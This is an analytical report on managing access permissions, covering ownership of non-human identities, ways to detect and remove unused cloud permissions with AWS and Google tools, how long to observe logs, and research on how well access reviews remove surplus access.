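Suppose 50 engineers at the hypothetical firm split ownership of its 17,000 non-human identities evenly, so that each owns 340. At ten minutes per identity, each engineer would need about 57 hours to review their share once, which is nearly a week and a half of full-time work. Four reviews a year would take each engineer nearly six weeks.

A firm that uses one of the published ratios to plan this work could be wrong by a factor of eight. The table applies each ratio to the same 1,000 employees and 50 owners.

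| Ratio | Where it comes from | Identities per owner | Hours per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 1 | Veza, customers' systems | 340 | 57 |
| 25–50 to 1 | Conference framing, no method | 500–1,000 | 83–167 |
| 82 to 1 | CyberArk, survey | 1,640 | 273 |
| 109 to 1 | Palo Alto Networks, survey | 2,180 | 363 |
| 144 to 1 | Cabra, customers' systems | 2,880 | 480 |

An owner can confirm in ten minutes that a familiar account is still in use, but investigating an old account whose purpose nobody wrote down takes longer. Appointing 200 owners instead of 50 would cut each person's share to about 14 hours, but the firm's total would still be about 2,800 hours.

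Grouping identities by program reduces the total review time. If an engineer's 340 identities belong to 40 programs, and each program takes half an hour, the review takes 20 hours. This works only if the owner checks what each identity in the group can do, since one of them may have an extra permission. The firm can also start with the most powerful accounts. Cabra found that 5.5 per cent of the AWS identities in Entro's data had administrator privileges. The same share of 17,000 identities would be 935, or about 19 per engineer. At ten minutes each, an engineer could review those in a little over three hours.

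### How to recognise a bad inventory

Accounts that appear in the logs but not on the list are the clearest sign that the list is incomplete, and they allow a rough estimate of how many identities are missing. Suppose the firm has listed 13,600 identities, and its logs show 10,000 active ones, of which 8,000 are on the list. The list covers 80 per cent of the active identities. If it covers the same share of the inactive ones, the true total is 13,600 ÷ 0.8, or 17,000, and 3,400 are missing. The real number is probably higher, because unused accounts are easier to overlook, and an application whose accounts the firm forgot to export may not send it logs either.

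A firm can easily find owners who have left by comparing the list with the personnel system. Finding a few is normal just after a resignation. If the number keeps growing, the firm is not transferring ownership when people leave.

A third sign is one person who owns hundreds of accounts. Often this is the administrator who imported the list and entered his own name to fill an empty field. All 50 engineers at the invented firm should cause concern, since each owns 340 accounts. Someone can pick ten of an engineer's accounts at random and ask the engineer what each one does and what would stop working without it. An engineer who can't answer is an owner in name only, but one who can may have 340 nearly identical accounts for a few programs.

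Senior managers may overestimate how well their organisation tracks machine accounts. In the ManageEngine survey, 80 per cent of top leaders believed their organisation tracked dormant or orphaned machine accounts, but barely half of practitioners confirmed it, according to CIO Influence. Help Net Security attributes part of this gap to dashboards that count the accounts a firm covers but don't show what those accounts can do or whether anyone uses them. A dashboard can also list an owner for every account even if some of those owners don't know the accounts exist.

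## Measuring and removing unused permissions

A complete inventory shows a firm which permissions each account holds. To find the excess, the firm must also know which permissions each account needs, and no system records that. The accounting system stores the clerk's permission to edit payroll records, and its logs may show when she last used it, but whether her job requires it depends partly on what her manager will ask her to do next month. Every method of measuring excess therefore uses something a computer can count as a proxy for need.

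### Excess grants and missing grants

*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem with a confusion matrix, a table that here sorts every possible grant of one permission to one person by whether it was made and whether it should have been. The invented firm has made 100,000 grants to its 1,000 employees. Suppose its systems offer 5,000 different permissions, so 5 million grants are possible. Suppose also that 22,800 of the existing grants are surplus and that employees lack 500 grants they need.

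| | Should be granted | Should not be granted |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 77,200 | 22,800 |
| Not granted | 500 | 4,899,500 |

Two error rates follow from the table:

- False discovery rate = excess grants ÷ all grants = 22,800 ÷ 100,000 = 22.8%
- False omission rate = missing grants ÷ all non-grants = 500 ÷ 4,900,000 ≈ 0.01%

The 500 missing permissions could delay half the workforce if each affected a different person, but the false omission rate is very low because its denominator includes millions of permissions that nobody needs. A more useful figure for a help desk is the share of needed permissions that are missing, which is 500 out of 77,700, or 0.6 per cent.

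Balanced accuracy, which Baumer and colleagues use as an overall score, has the same problem. It averages the share of needed permissions that people have and the share of unneeded permissions that they lack. The invented firm scores 99.4 per cent, although more than a fifth of the permissions it has granted are unneeded.

The 22.8 per cent is the average estimate of ten identity management specialists whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed in Germany. All had at least five years' experience, and six were consultants. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, and one standard deviation either side of the average gives 16,400 to 29,200 surplus grants at the invented firm. That range reflects only how much the specialists disagreed, and they could share the same error. For instance, consultants may see a disproportionate number of firms with untidy access. Two of the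 four researchers also worked for Nexis, which sells software for access reviews. The estimate is based on judgement, not a count of surplus grants, but it is reasonable for planning.

Counting unneeded permissions would require a reliable list of what everyone should have. Researchers who ran an experiment on access reviews acknowledge that real organisations lack such a list. For the experiment, they invented a marketing department and decided in advance which permissions its staff needed.

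### Use, colleagues and written rules

Recent use is the easiest substitute for need. If the clerk has not opened the payroll records in 90 days, software can list that permission as surplus. The listing will be wrong if she needs the records only at year end. Software that treats use as need will also leave access in place for a clerk who looks up her colleagues' salaries every week without a work reason.

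Logs can also overstate use. On Google's cloud platform, someone who edits a virtual machine through the web console also uses the permission to view its settings, because the console displays them. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* adds that a program that asks the platform to test a set of permissions effectively uses all of them. A script that checks its own access every night could make every permission it checks look necessary.

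Another approach is to compare the clerk with her colleagues. If she has payroll access and the other accounts-payable clerks do not, it is probably left over from an earlier job. The comparison fails if all the clerks have the same surplus access, because none of them stands out. It also wrongly flags people with unusual duties, and the nightly payment program may have no equivalent to compare it with. Colleagues' access can also be used to decide what to grant, but *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security* (2022) warns that giving every identity in a group the access that some of its members use creates excess.

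Written policy, such as a role definition, avoids some of these errors. It can include the year-end task that 90 days of logs would miss, and it doesn't count snooping as a business need. Baumer and colleagues use security policy as the ground truth in their matrix. But someone has to write the policy and keep it current. An administrator who didn't know what a job required when he granted access won't know when he writes the role definition either. If the resulting policy is too generous, a firm that compares its grants with it will find little excess.

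For software, the source code can serve as the written policy, because it contains every request the program can make, including those it makes only once a year. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) presents a tool that works out from a program's code which permissions its requests need, then compares them with those the developer granted. The tool misses requests that pass through some outside libraries, so it can mistake a needed permission for an excess one.

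These substitutes go wrong in different ways, so a firm can learn more by combining them. Removing a permission is fairly safe if the clerk has not used it for a year, her colleagues do not have it, and her role definition omits it. If she has not used it but her role definition includes it, someone should ask her whether she needs it.

### From a log to a smaller policy

Right-sizing means limiting an identity's permissions to those it has used, according to its activity records. On a cloud platform, permissions are set in documents called policies, which list the actions an identity may take on each resource. Suppose the nightly payment program runs on AWS and collects invoices from a file store there, but its developer gave it every permission on all of the firm's file stores.

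The team that owns the program starts by checking what the logs leave out. AWS can draft a policy from CloudTrail, its record of activity in a customer's account. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the draft does not identify individual actions for data events, the category that includes reading a stored file. The draft would therefore show that the program used file storage but not that it read files, so the team would have to add that permission by hand. CloudTrail also does not track PassRole, the permission to give an AWS service an identity it can act with.

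Next the team chooses an observation window, the period of activity to examine, which should include everything the program does. In an example from AWS, a developer picks 15 days because she tested her application within that time. This is sensible if her tests covered every function, but a program in ordinary use may take a year to perform all of its functions.

The team then replaces the draft's placeholders for resource names with the invoice folder, so the program cannot read other files. The team should also look for actions that do not belong in the draft. AWS includes denied requests when it drafts a policy, so an action it refused last month can appear among the proposed permissions.

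Before using the new policy, the team runs the program under it in a test environment, including the month-end and year-end work. The team should also try a few actions the policy no longer allows, to check that AWS refuses them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran such checks, which they call negative controls, and AWS refused every removed action they tried.

AWS adds together the permissions from all the policies attached to an identity, so to apply the narrow policy, the team has to attach it and also detach the broad one. If the team forgets to detach the broad policy, the program keeps all its old access. The 2022 constraint-programming paper instead joins the two policies with a logical AND, so that a request succeeds only if both allow it. The original policy can stay in place, and the team can undo the change by removing the new one.

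Lastly, the team needs a fast way to undo the change. It should save the old policy and decide who may restore it overnight if supplier payments fail. Restoring the old policy also restores all the excess permissions, so once someone has identified the missing permission, the team should return to the smaller policy and add only that one. The team should keep the saved copy until the program has completed a full year's work.

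### Netflix, AWS and Google

Netflix published *Repokid*, an early tool that automated most of this. It removes an AWS role's permissions for services the role has not used. An AWS role is an identity that a program can take on. Repokid edits only inline policies, each of which belongs to a single role, so its changes cannot reduce another role's access.

Netflix gave every new application a basic set of permissions, then used a tool called Repokid to monitor the application and remove the permissions it did not use, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec's summary of a 2018 talk. If Repokid detected a failure, it restored the permissions. An abandoned application eventually lost all its permissions, without anyone having to notice that its developers had moved on. In *Automatic Least Privilege in AWS*, a talk on the Netflix system, McPeak argues for automating this work because tuning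 permissions is a low priority for most developers.

Repokid's main limitation was its data, which came from AWS's Access Advisor. Policy Sentry's *Comparison to other tools* points out that Access Advisor recorded when a role had last used a service but not which actions it had taken there. If an application read one file a day, Repokid could detect only that the application used file storage, so it kept the permission to delete files as well.

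AWS has since begun recording individual actions, starting with file storage in June 2020 and expanding rapidly in 2023, according to ramimac.me's *Steampipe + Access Advisor*. Late that year, AWS launched an unused-access analyzer that could detect unused permissions by service for all services and by action for 200 of them (InfoQ, 2023).

The analyzer lists unused roles, passwords and access keys. For active identities, it lists unused services and actions. The customer chooses a tracking period of 1 to 365 days, according to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*, and the default was 90 days at launch. The analyzer skips any identity newer than the tracking period. This gives new programs time to use their permissions before they are flagged, but a firm that chooses 365 days will get no findings about identities less than a year old. Administrators can also exclude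 accounts, or identities with a particular tag. These exclusions make sense for emergency accounts, but excess permissions can build up unnoticed in the excluded accounts and identities.

For an identity with too much access, AWS recommends a smaller policy that keeps any existing limits on resources and conditions. The customer decides whether to use it. A separate feature drafts policies from logs, but it can look back only 90 days, which AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas* lists as both the default and the maximum. A firm that accepts a draft may therefore lose a permission that a year of monitoring had shown to be in use.

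The analyzer's findings can also appear in Security Hub, AWS's dashboard for security problems, where the window is fixed at 90 days. AWS rechecks the findings there every 24 hours and closes any whose permission or identity has become active again. An attacker who starts using a forgotten access key would therefore also close the finding about it, so security staff should check why an old identity has become active before they treat the problem as solved.

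Google Cloud's IAM recommender compares the permissions an identity has with those it used in the last 90 days. It then suggests removing a role, which there means a bundle of permissions, or replacing it with a smaller one. By default it waits for 90 days of data. Customers can reduce that to 30 or 60 days for roles granted on a single project, but Google warns that doing so may affect accuracy.

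Google also uses machine learning to predict which unused permissions an identity will probably need. If people who use permissions A and B usually use C as well, Google may suggest keeping C for someone who has used only A and B. This comparison with peers is meant to correct errors that come from judging need by recent use. It should prevent some interruptions, but it may also keep access that a particular person has no reason to hold.

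Choosing the replacement is difficult. Google offers hundreds of ready-made roles, and finding the smallest number that together cover an identity's permissions is the set cover problem. Google Cloud notes that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is both exact and fast on every large case. A custom role can match the observed use closely, but the customer has to maintain it. Google updates its ready-made roles, but they may include many permissions the identity has never used. To limit the number of custom roles, the recommender stops proposing new ones once an organisation has 100.

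Google's tool doesn't analyse conditional grants or access given in some other ways, such as through access control lists. Suggestions for replacing the three broadest roles at project level or above are free, but most others require a paid security product. Google never applies a recommendation automatically. It promises not to suggest removing a permission that an identity used in the last 90 days, but says it cannot guarantee that a change won't break something.

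### What researchers have measured

In *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, Sanders and Yue (2018) treated a permission policy as a prediction of what people will need to do, which can be checked against later logs of what they did. They argued that such policies are always imperfect and have to balance the risk of granting too much against the work of adding missing permissions.

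*Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) describes a larger test, using 16 months of AWS records from one software company that covered 4.7 million actions by 38 users. The company let its users do everything. This is poor security, but it made the logs useful for research because they recorded what people chose to do without restrictions. Sanders and Yue built policies from one period and scored them on the next.

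Researchers compared two ways of building an access policy from logs. The simple method gave each user the permissions that user had already used. The other derived rules from patterns in the attributes of the user, the action and the circumstances, such as location. With 30 days of logs, the rules allowed a larger share of later requests than the simple method did with 120 days. They also granted less unnecessary access than the simple method did with 3 days of logs.

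Their scoring has two weaknesses for a firm planning to remove access. First, it counts every request, so frequent requests dominate the score. If a user makes one kind of request every day and another once a year, a policy that blocks the yearly one still scores 99.7 per cent, because it allows 365 of the 366 requests. Second, it measures over-granting as a share of all valid combinations of attributes, which numbered between 1.5 billion and 8.6 billion in this comparison. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean at least 1.5 million combinations allowed unnecessarily.

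The logs may be more useful than the scores. Active users performed an average of 66 different actions in the first month and 63 in the last, but 168 over all 16 months. A one-month window would have captured less than 40 per cent of the different actions they performed. Some of the difference probably came from people changing jobs and no longer needing all 168, and the users active in each period also differed. Even so, limiting everyone's access to what they had used in the previous month would have interrupted a lot of work at this company.

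Sanders and Yue left machine accounts out of the test because their behaviour was so consistent that a policy taken straight from the logs would have few errors of either kind. They did not publish figures to support this, but the claim is encouraging for firms with thousands of service accounts. Programs repeat the tasks they are coded to do, so right-sizing from logs should work better for them than for people, provided the log window includes their rarest tasks.

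In the most recent large measurement, Yeboah-Duako and Datta used code instead of logs. They examined 789 open-source applications written for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small pieces of code, called functions, on demand, and found excess permissions in 47.7 per cent of them. The applications had a median of 9 permissions and needed a median of 1. These medians include the slightly more than half of applications that had no excess, so the difference between them is not a typical surplus.

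Wildcards make averages less informative here. A wildcard grants every action that matches a pattern, so a single asterisk can grant every action in a service or on the whole platform. Applications with wildcards averaged 2,878 permissions, compared with 15 for those without. The study also gives two different overall averages, 419 in one place and 683 in another. A few wildcards can account for most of a firm's unused permissions, so the firm can fix those and greatly reduce its total without changing most of its accounts.

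Another common cause of excess permissions was that functions shared a policy. Nearly 89 per cent of the applications used a single policy for all their functions. In one task-management application, five functions shared six permissions although each needed only one, which made 30 grants where 5 were needed. The function that listed tasks, for example, could also delete them.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta chose five applications to test their reduced policies, but one failed to deploy. They ran 31 functions from the other four with the old and new permissions, in an emulator and, where possible, on AWS. They found one genuine failure, caused by a request that the tool had missed in an outside library. This is a good result, but they counted a function as unharmed if it failed in the same way under both policies. Several did, and for those the test can't establish whether the smaller policy would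 have worked.

The sample also covers only public code for one platform and excludes applications that did not define a policy. It probably contains more demonstrations and side projects than a company's payment systems would, so the 47.7 per cent figure should not be applied directly to a firm's service accounts.

### How long to watch

Suppose an employee needs a permission at unpredictable times, on average once every 90 days. If the uses are independent, the chance that a window of w days contains none of them is

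e^(−w/90)

The permission would look unused in 37 per cent of 90-day windows and 1.7 per cent of one-year windows. If a job instead runs on a fixed date each year, a 90-day window that starts on a random day will miss it about three times in four, because the window covers only about a quarter of the year.

| Window | Random use, once in 90 days on average | First day of each quarter | One fixed day a year |
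|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 72% missed | 67% missed | 92% missed |
| 90 days | 37% missed | 1% missed | 75% missed |
| 180 days | 14% missed | 0% missed | 51% missed |
| 365 days | 1.7% missed | 0% missed | 0% missed |

A 90-day window therefore usually catches quarterly work but often misses annual work. Even a 365-day window can miss an annual job if its date moves. If the accounts closed on 3 January last year and will close on 5 January this year, a one-year window ending on 4 January contains neither date. Checking thirteen months of the firm's own logs would avoid this.

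These errors add up across a firm. Suppose each of 1,000 employees needs 10 permissions that they use at random, once every 90 days on average. A single 90-day check would wrongly list about 3,700 of these 10,000 grants as surplus. If it also found all 22,800 grants that are surplus, about one in seven permissions on the list would be needed. A one-year check would wrongly list only about 170.

Continuous removal interrupts employees much more often than a single check. A permission of this kind has about four gaps in use a year, and 37 per cent of them exceed 90 days. If software removed each permission after 90 days without use, the employee would lose it and have to get it back about 1.5 times a year. Across the 10,000 grants, that would cause about 41 interruptions a day, compared with about two for a one-year window.

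But with a longer window, the firm takes longer to notice permissions that people no longer need. If each employee stops needing two permissions a year, and used both until the day they became unnecessary, a 90-day window leaves about 500 of these grants unnoticed at any time, and a one-year window leaves 2,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the permissions allow and how quickly the firm can restore them. Staff can probably tolerate losing access to an old report if they can get it back in five minutes. For permission to change suppliers' bank details, the firm may prefer a short window and more interruptions. For the nightly payment run, it should wait a full year or read the code.

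No observation window is long enough to reveal every permission needed in an emergency. An administrator may need the right to restore the ledger from a backup only once in ten years, and the logs will show no use of it before then. The firm has to identify these permissions from its recovery plans and exclude them from automatic removal. It should then keep them in a separate account that raises an alarm when anyone signs in. The permissions remain available in an emergency, but a thief who steals the administrator's everyday password does not get them.

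## Running access reviews and judging their results

Activity logs alone cannot show whether the clerk still needs the payroll records. In an access review, the firm asks someone who should know, one permission at a time. Auditors expect reviews, so firms may run them on schedule even if they remove very little access. A firm that wants to reduce excess access also has to check whether its reviews are removing it.

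### From a snapshot to a revocation

The firm first decides which systems and accounts to cover. The investment bank in the Dartmouth field study limited its review to applications relevant to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A narrow scope lets a firm review its payment systems more often than its meeting-room calendar. Baumer and colleagues suggest reducing the work by showing reviewers only permissions that are new or have changed since the last review. But if a reviewer carelessly approves a permission, nobody looks at it again unless it changes.

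Staff then export the permissions, job titles and reporting lines as they stand on one date. Sinclair and colleagues report that the bank's staff could finish their review only because they worked from such a snapshot and refreshed it just a few times. Otherwise they would have spent all their time keeping track of who reported to whom. But a snapshot goes out of date, so someone should compare each revocation with the current personnel record before carrying it out. If the clerk changes jobs in the second week of the review, for example, her old manager may revoke something her new job requires.

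No reviewer is ideal. A clerk's manager knows her work but may not know what a permission in the accounting system lets her do, and the application's owner, who does know, may never have met her. The clerk knows best what she uses, but she may want to keep some access just in case. Since nobody should have the final say over their own access, a workable order is to ask the clerk first and her manager second, and to send only the most powerful permissions to the application's owner as well.

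Each permission needs a description in plain words. A manager who sees "AP_INV_POST_02" will probably approve it because she doesn't know what it is, but she can make a decision about "releases supplier invoices for payment; granted in 2024 as holiday cover; last used in March". The bank required application owners to write readable descriptions, but some were unclear or missing. Some employees also didn't know that the green button they clicked launched the application named in the review, so they gave up access they needed.

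In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) concluded from interviews that reviewers need to understand the user, the user's job, the access and its history. Specialists interviewed by Baumer and colleagues agreed that more information helps, but warned that too much can hide what matters.

Reviewers should be able to keep a permission, revoke it or pass the decision to someone who knows more. With only the first two choices, they have to guess about any permission they don't recognise. The firm also needs a rule for permissions that nobody decides on. If it leaves them in place, managers can keep their staff's access by ignoring the review. If it removes them automatically, payroll could stop because a manager was ill and missed the review. Sending undecided permissions to the manager's own manager is slower but safer.

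Some firms ask reviewers to write a reason for each decision, but this does little good if nobody reads the reasons. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues that his firm once required a note on every permission, and one reviewer typed question marks into every box.

A decision to revoke has no effect until an administrator or a program removes the permission from the system. Staff should then export the permissions again and check that the revoked ones are gone. They also need a quick way to restore access, because some revocations will be wrong. The evidence for the auditor should include the snapshot, each decision with its date and reviewer, and the second export, which the firm needs to prove that someone acted on the decisions.

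### How often the rules require a review

The required interval between reviews depends on the industry. Companies that store, process or transmit payment card data follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS). Version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, was still current in June 2026, when the Council invited comments on it, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*. Financial firms in the European Union must follow Delegated Regulation 2024/1774. US federal agencies use SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

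| Text | What it covers | Longest interval allowed |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 7.2.4 | User accounts | Six months |
| PCI DSS 7.2.5.1 | Application and system accounts | Set by the firm's own risk analysis |
| EU 2024/1774, Article 21 | Systems that support critical or important functions | Six months |
| EU 2024/1774, Article 21 | All other systems | One year |
| NIST SP 800-53, AC-2 and AC-6(7) | Accounts and users' privileges | Set by the organisation |

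Item 7.2.4 covers outside suppliers' accounts. The firm must deal with any inappropriate access, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. The requirement became mandatory after 31 March 2025, according to the compliance reference site myctrl.tools.

Item 7.2.5.1 covers service accounts. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 7.2.5.1* explains that each review must confirm that the access still suits the account's function. The requirement sets no fixed interval, though WithPCI, a guide to the standard, advises reviewing these accounts every six months too. Assessors check that the firm carried out the risk analysis properly and keeps to the interval it chose. This flexibility makes sense for a program whose code rarely changes, but an understaffed firm could also use it to justify a very long interval.

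Article 21 of the European regulation requires an "update" of access rights at these intervals, not a review, though in practice a firm can hardly update access without first checking it. Article 20 requires a process for reviewing accounts but sets no interval. Article 21 also requires firms to withdraw access "without undue delay" once it is no longer necessary, so a bank that learns in March that a clerk has changed jobs cannot wait for a December review to remove access the clerk no longer needs.

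Baumer and colleagues say that most access reviews are required only once a year, but that some organisations run them every quarter in case one fails because too few managers take part. In a large organisation, the next review may start before staff have finished the last one.

### Why one firm revoked 1.2 per cent and another far more

At the investment bank, the review cut most employees' active permissions by 30 to 50 per cent. Employees reviewed their own access first, and in that phase alone they gave up 15 per cent of their access to applications, more than the bank's staff had expected. Bank technologists said that employees "just didn't want to worry about" applications they didn't need. Employees also knew that their managers would review their access next, so giving up surplus access could only make them look better.

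*Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes a quarterly review that had a very different result, at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The company asked 855 reviewers to make 71,464 decisions about 10,891 employees' access to 13 application systems. The reviewers kept 93.9 per cent of the permissions, revoked 1.2 per cent and left 4.8 per cent undecided. The full paper also appears in Groll's 2025 dissertation, *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*.

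Groll and colleagues had expected most decisions to be approvals, because most permissions are correct. Three of the four worked at Nexis, a review-software vendor that benefits if firms think their current reviews are weak, but the rate comes directly from the company's records.

The two figures also measure different things. The bank's figure is how much a typical employee's access shrank, while the company's is a share of all decisions. The bank's employees had hundreds of permissions each, and the company's review covered an average of fewer than seven per employee. The bank's reduction also included access that employees needed, and Sinclair and colleagues do not say how much of that access administrators later restored.

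The firms' review histories probably matter more. The bank exempted business units that already had their own review process, so the units it did review may have had years of excess to clear. The European company ran its review every quarter, and frequent reviews should each find less because excess has less time to build up between them.

For this reason, a low revocation rate is hard to interpret. Baumer and colleagues compare the 1.2 per cent with their specialists' estimate that 22.8 per cent of permissions are surplus, and take it as a sign that reviewers miss most of the excess. If that estimate applied to this company, its reviewers were finding only about one surplus permission in 19. But in the simple model of accumulation and review, once excess has stopped growing, each review removes exactly as much as has built up since the last one. A rate of 1.2 per cent could then come from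 either of these firms:

- Reviewers find 5 per cent of the surplus, and about 23 per cent of all permissions are surplus before each review.
- Reviewers find 90 per cent of the surplus, and about 1.3 per cent of all permissions are surplus before each review.

Their revocation reports would look identical, although one has almost 18 times as much excess as the other. To tell them apart, a firm has to measure how much of the excess its reviewers find.

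### An experiment with 102 reviewers

Researchers can measure this directly if they know the right answers in advance, as Baumer and colleagues did for their invented marketing department. It had 160 permissions to review, 80 necessary and 80 surplus. The 102 participants were mostly students of business informatics and IT security at a German university. The researchers gave them a one-page description of each team's work and explained the harm that surplus or missing permissions could do.

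The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of 34. One group saw each permission with no answer selected, another saw "approve" already selected, and the third saw "remove". Everyone could change any answer. On average, participants took 22 minutes, or about 8 seconds per decision.

| Answer already selected | Accepted | Surplus among permissions kept | Average time | Surplus kept, of 80 | Needed but revoked, of 80 |
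|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 21.0% | 26 min | 20 | 8 |
| Approve | 58.7% | 20.8% | 19 min | 21 | 7 |
| Remove | 51.8% | 22.9% | 21 min | 16 | 13 |

The last two columns are not in the paper but follow from its averages for revocations and balanced accuracy. By count, the "remove" group left about 16 surplus permissions in place, compared with about 20 for the group with no default, and it wrongly revoked about five more that people needed. This complicates Baumer and colleagues' conclusion that the "remove" group revoked fewer surplus permissions, which they based on the larger percentage of surplus among the permissions it kept. That figure is an average of each participant's own percentage, so someone who keeps only ten permissions, five of them surplus, scores 50 per cent despite having missed only five.

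The three groups differed significantly in number of revocations, mental demand and frustration. In pairwise tests, the "remove" group found the work significantly less mentally demanding and less frustrating than the group with no default. Baumer and colleagues do not report the time savings as significant.

None of the three measures of quality differed significantly, but the experiment was too small to rule out a medium or small effect. It had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a large effect, 60 per cent for a medium one and 13 per cent for a small one.

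Better defaults might help more. Baumer and colleagues regrouped the answers to simulate one review in which every preselected answer was right and another in which every one was wrong. Surplus permissions made up 17.8 per cent of those kept in the first review and 23.8 per cent in the second. A lot of surplus remained even when every default was right, because participants often overruled the defaults. The simulation combined answers from different people, so it can only suggest how one person would respond to correct defaults.

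Some features of the study limit what a firm can conclude from it. Half of the permissions were surplus, probably far more than in most firms. The participants did not know the employees, faced no consequences for bad decisions, and were rewarded only with a raffle for a €100 gift card. The experiment ran on NEXIS 4, a commercial product from Nexis, where two of the four researchers worked. Still, the researchers published their data and analysis, and reported that a simple default did not improve quality, a result that a vendor would not have wanted.

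Jaferian and colleagues had tested a different improvement ten years earlier. They designed an interface called AuthzMap, based on their interviews, and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. It made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, more accurate in one and less accurate in one. In both experiments, changing the interface improved efficiency more than accuracy. That is still useful to a firm whose managers are short of time, but a new interface alone is unlikely to remove much more excess access.

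### Why reviewers keep too much

Reviewers have good reasons to approve a permission they are unsure about. Like administrators, they hear about it when someone lacks access, but rarely when someone has too much. A manager is solely responsible for a mistaken revocation, but he shares the blame for an unneeded permission with everyone who approved it before him. Revoking access also means taking something away from someone he works with every day.

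Baumer and colleagues' experiment removed nearly all of these pressures, and participants still kept too many permissions. The group with no default accepted 57.8 per cent of permissions when the right answer was 50. On average, its participants kept 20 surplus permissions and revoked 8 needed ones. If they had only been careless, the two numbers should have been closer.

Baumer and colleagues suggest that status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, may explain this. The instructions said that the employees already had these permissions and would lose any that the reviewer rejected, so approval meant no change. The bias would also explain why preselecting "approve" made so little difference, since participants were already inclined to approve. Preselecting "remove" made removal the easy choice, and the acceptance rate fell to 51.8 per cent.

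But the experiment did not test this explanation, and there is a simpler one. The instructions also warned that someone who lost a necessary permission might be unable to work until they got it back through a slow request. Participants who took that seriously might reasonably keep any permission they were unsure about. If reviewers are following habit, changing the default may help, but if they are worried about slow requests, the firm should make it faster to restore access.

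The specialists whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed expected defaults to save time but worried that reviewers would accept them without thinking. Two participants did so, one approving everything in the "approve" group and the other removing everything in the "remove" group. A firm might therefore preselect "approve" for harmless software and "remove" for access to servers, as Baumer and colleagues suggest, so that a thoughtless answer does less damage. For access that keeps an essential service running, it is safer to preselect nothing and make the reviewer choose.

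### What a review would do at the invented firm

If the invented firm's reviewers revoke 1.2 per cent of its 100,000 grants, the same rate as at the European company, they remove 1,200 grants. Even if every revocation is correct, the surplus falls only from 22,800 to 21,600 grants, or from 22.8 per cent of all grants to 21.9 per cent of the remaining 98,800.

At the experiment's average pace, the 100,000 decisions would take about 229 hours. If 50 managers with 20 employees each shared the work, each manager would make 2,000 decisions in a little over four and a half hours. A review every six months would double this. These figures cover only the time spent making decisions, not breaks, preparation or chasing managers who haven't answered. They also depend on managers deciding as carefully on the 2,000th permission as students did on the 160th.

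If the managers instead performed like the group with no default, they would find about 75 per cent of the surplus grants and wrongly revoke about 10 per cent of the needed ones. The review would remove about 17,100 surplus grants and reduce the share of surplus to 7.6 per cent, a far better result. But it would also remove about 7,700 needed grants, or nearly eight per employee, and overwhelm the help desk.

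The same error rates look much worse at the invented firm than in the experiment because the firm has far more needed permissions to revoke by mistake. About 31 per cent of its revocations would be wrong, compared with about 12 per cent in the experiment. Managers would probably make fewer mistakes about staff they know well, and they would certainly hear more complaints than the students did. Still, a firm that pushes its reviewers to revoke more has to count the permissions it later restores, because thousands of the revocations could be mistakes.

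Reviewing permissions in meaningful groups would reduce both the work and the risk of wrong revocations. If the clerk has left a project, her manager can revoke all 12 of her permissions for it with one decision. The firm could also start with permissions that nobody has used for a year. These are more likely to be surplus, so a smaller share of the revocations would be wrong.

### How to recognise a review done without thought

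The completion rate, the share of permissions on which reviewers made a decision, is the easiest number for firms to report. At the European company it was about 95 per cent. A manager who approves everything in two minutes completes 100 per cent of the review, as did the student who approved all 160 permissions. The rate also gives the same weight to permission to read the canteen menu as to permission to change suppliers' bank details, so the 5 per cent that the company's reviewers left undecided could include the most dangerous access.

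The bank had this problem too. Enough employees took part to satisfy its auditors, but some business units showed little commitment, and staff could not tell how much the review had reduced the bank's risk. One staff member pointed out that removing twice as many permissions from Alice as from Bob did not necessarily mean her risk had fallen twice as much.

Uniform answers are a better warning sign, but careful reviewers can give them too. At the European company, the average reviewer made about 80 decisions and revoked one permission. If revocations were spread at random, about a third of reviewers would have approved everything even if all of them were careful. Someone should therefore check what a reviewer approved before accusing them of carelessness. If the list includes employees who have left, the reviewer probably didn't read it.

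Completion time helps identify poor reviews only when it is very short. In the Baumer experiment, the time participants took did not correlate significantly with the quality of their answers. But six participants finished in six minutes or less, at most 2.25 seconds per decision, and their balanced accuracy averaged 77.1 per cent. The department started at 87.2 per cent, so on this measure those six reviews left it worse off, on average, than no review. Because some people are quick, Baumer and colleagues suggest asking a second person to check such answers rather than discarding them automatically.

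Participants also judged their own performance fairly well. Their ratings correlated with their balanced accuracy at 0.61, so a firm could ask its managers how confident they are. But the students had no reason to exaggerate, whereas a manager who knows that a low rating means more work will probably learn to give a high one.

Seeded test cases are the most direct measure of how well reviewers catch wrong permissions. In crowd labelling, where many people tag data such as photographs of galaxies, researchers can check the taggers against items whose correct tags they already know. For an access review, staff can add a few false permissions to each manager's list, such as payroll access for a clerk who has never had it. These permissions exist only on the list, so nobody gains access if the manager approves them.

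Five test cases per manager are enough to spot the worst reviewers. A manager who finds 75 per cent of surplus permissions has only a 0.1 per cent chance of missing all five, compared with 77 per cent for a manager who finds 5 per cent. Across the firm, 50 managers would have 250 test cases, and the share they catch is an estimate of the share of real surplus permissions they find. If they catch 60 per cent and correctly revoke 3,000 real permissions, there were probably about 5,000 to find, so about 2,000 remain, a number that can't be calculated from the revocation rate alone.

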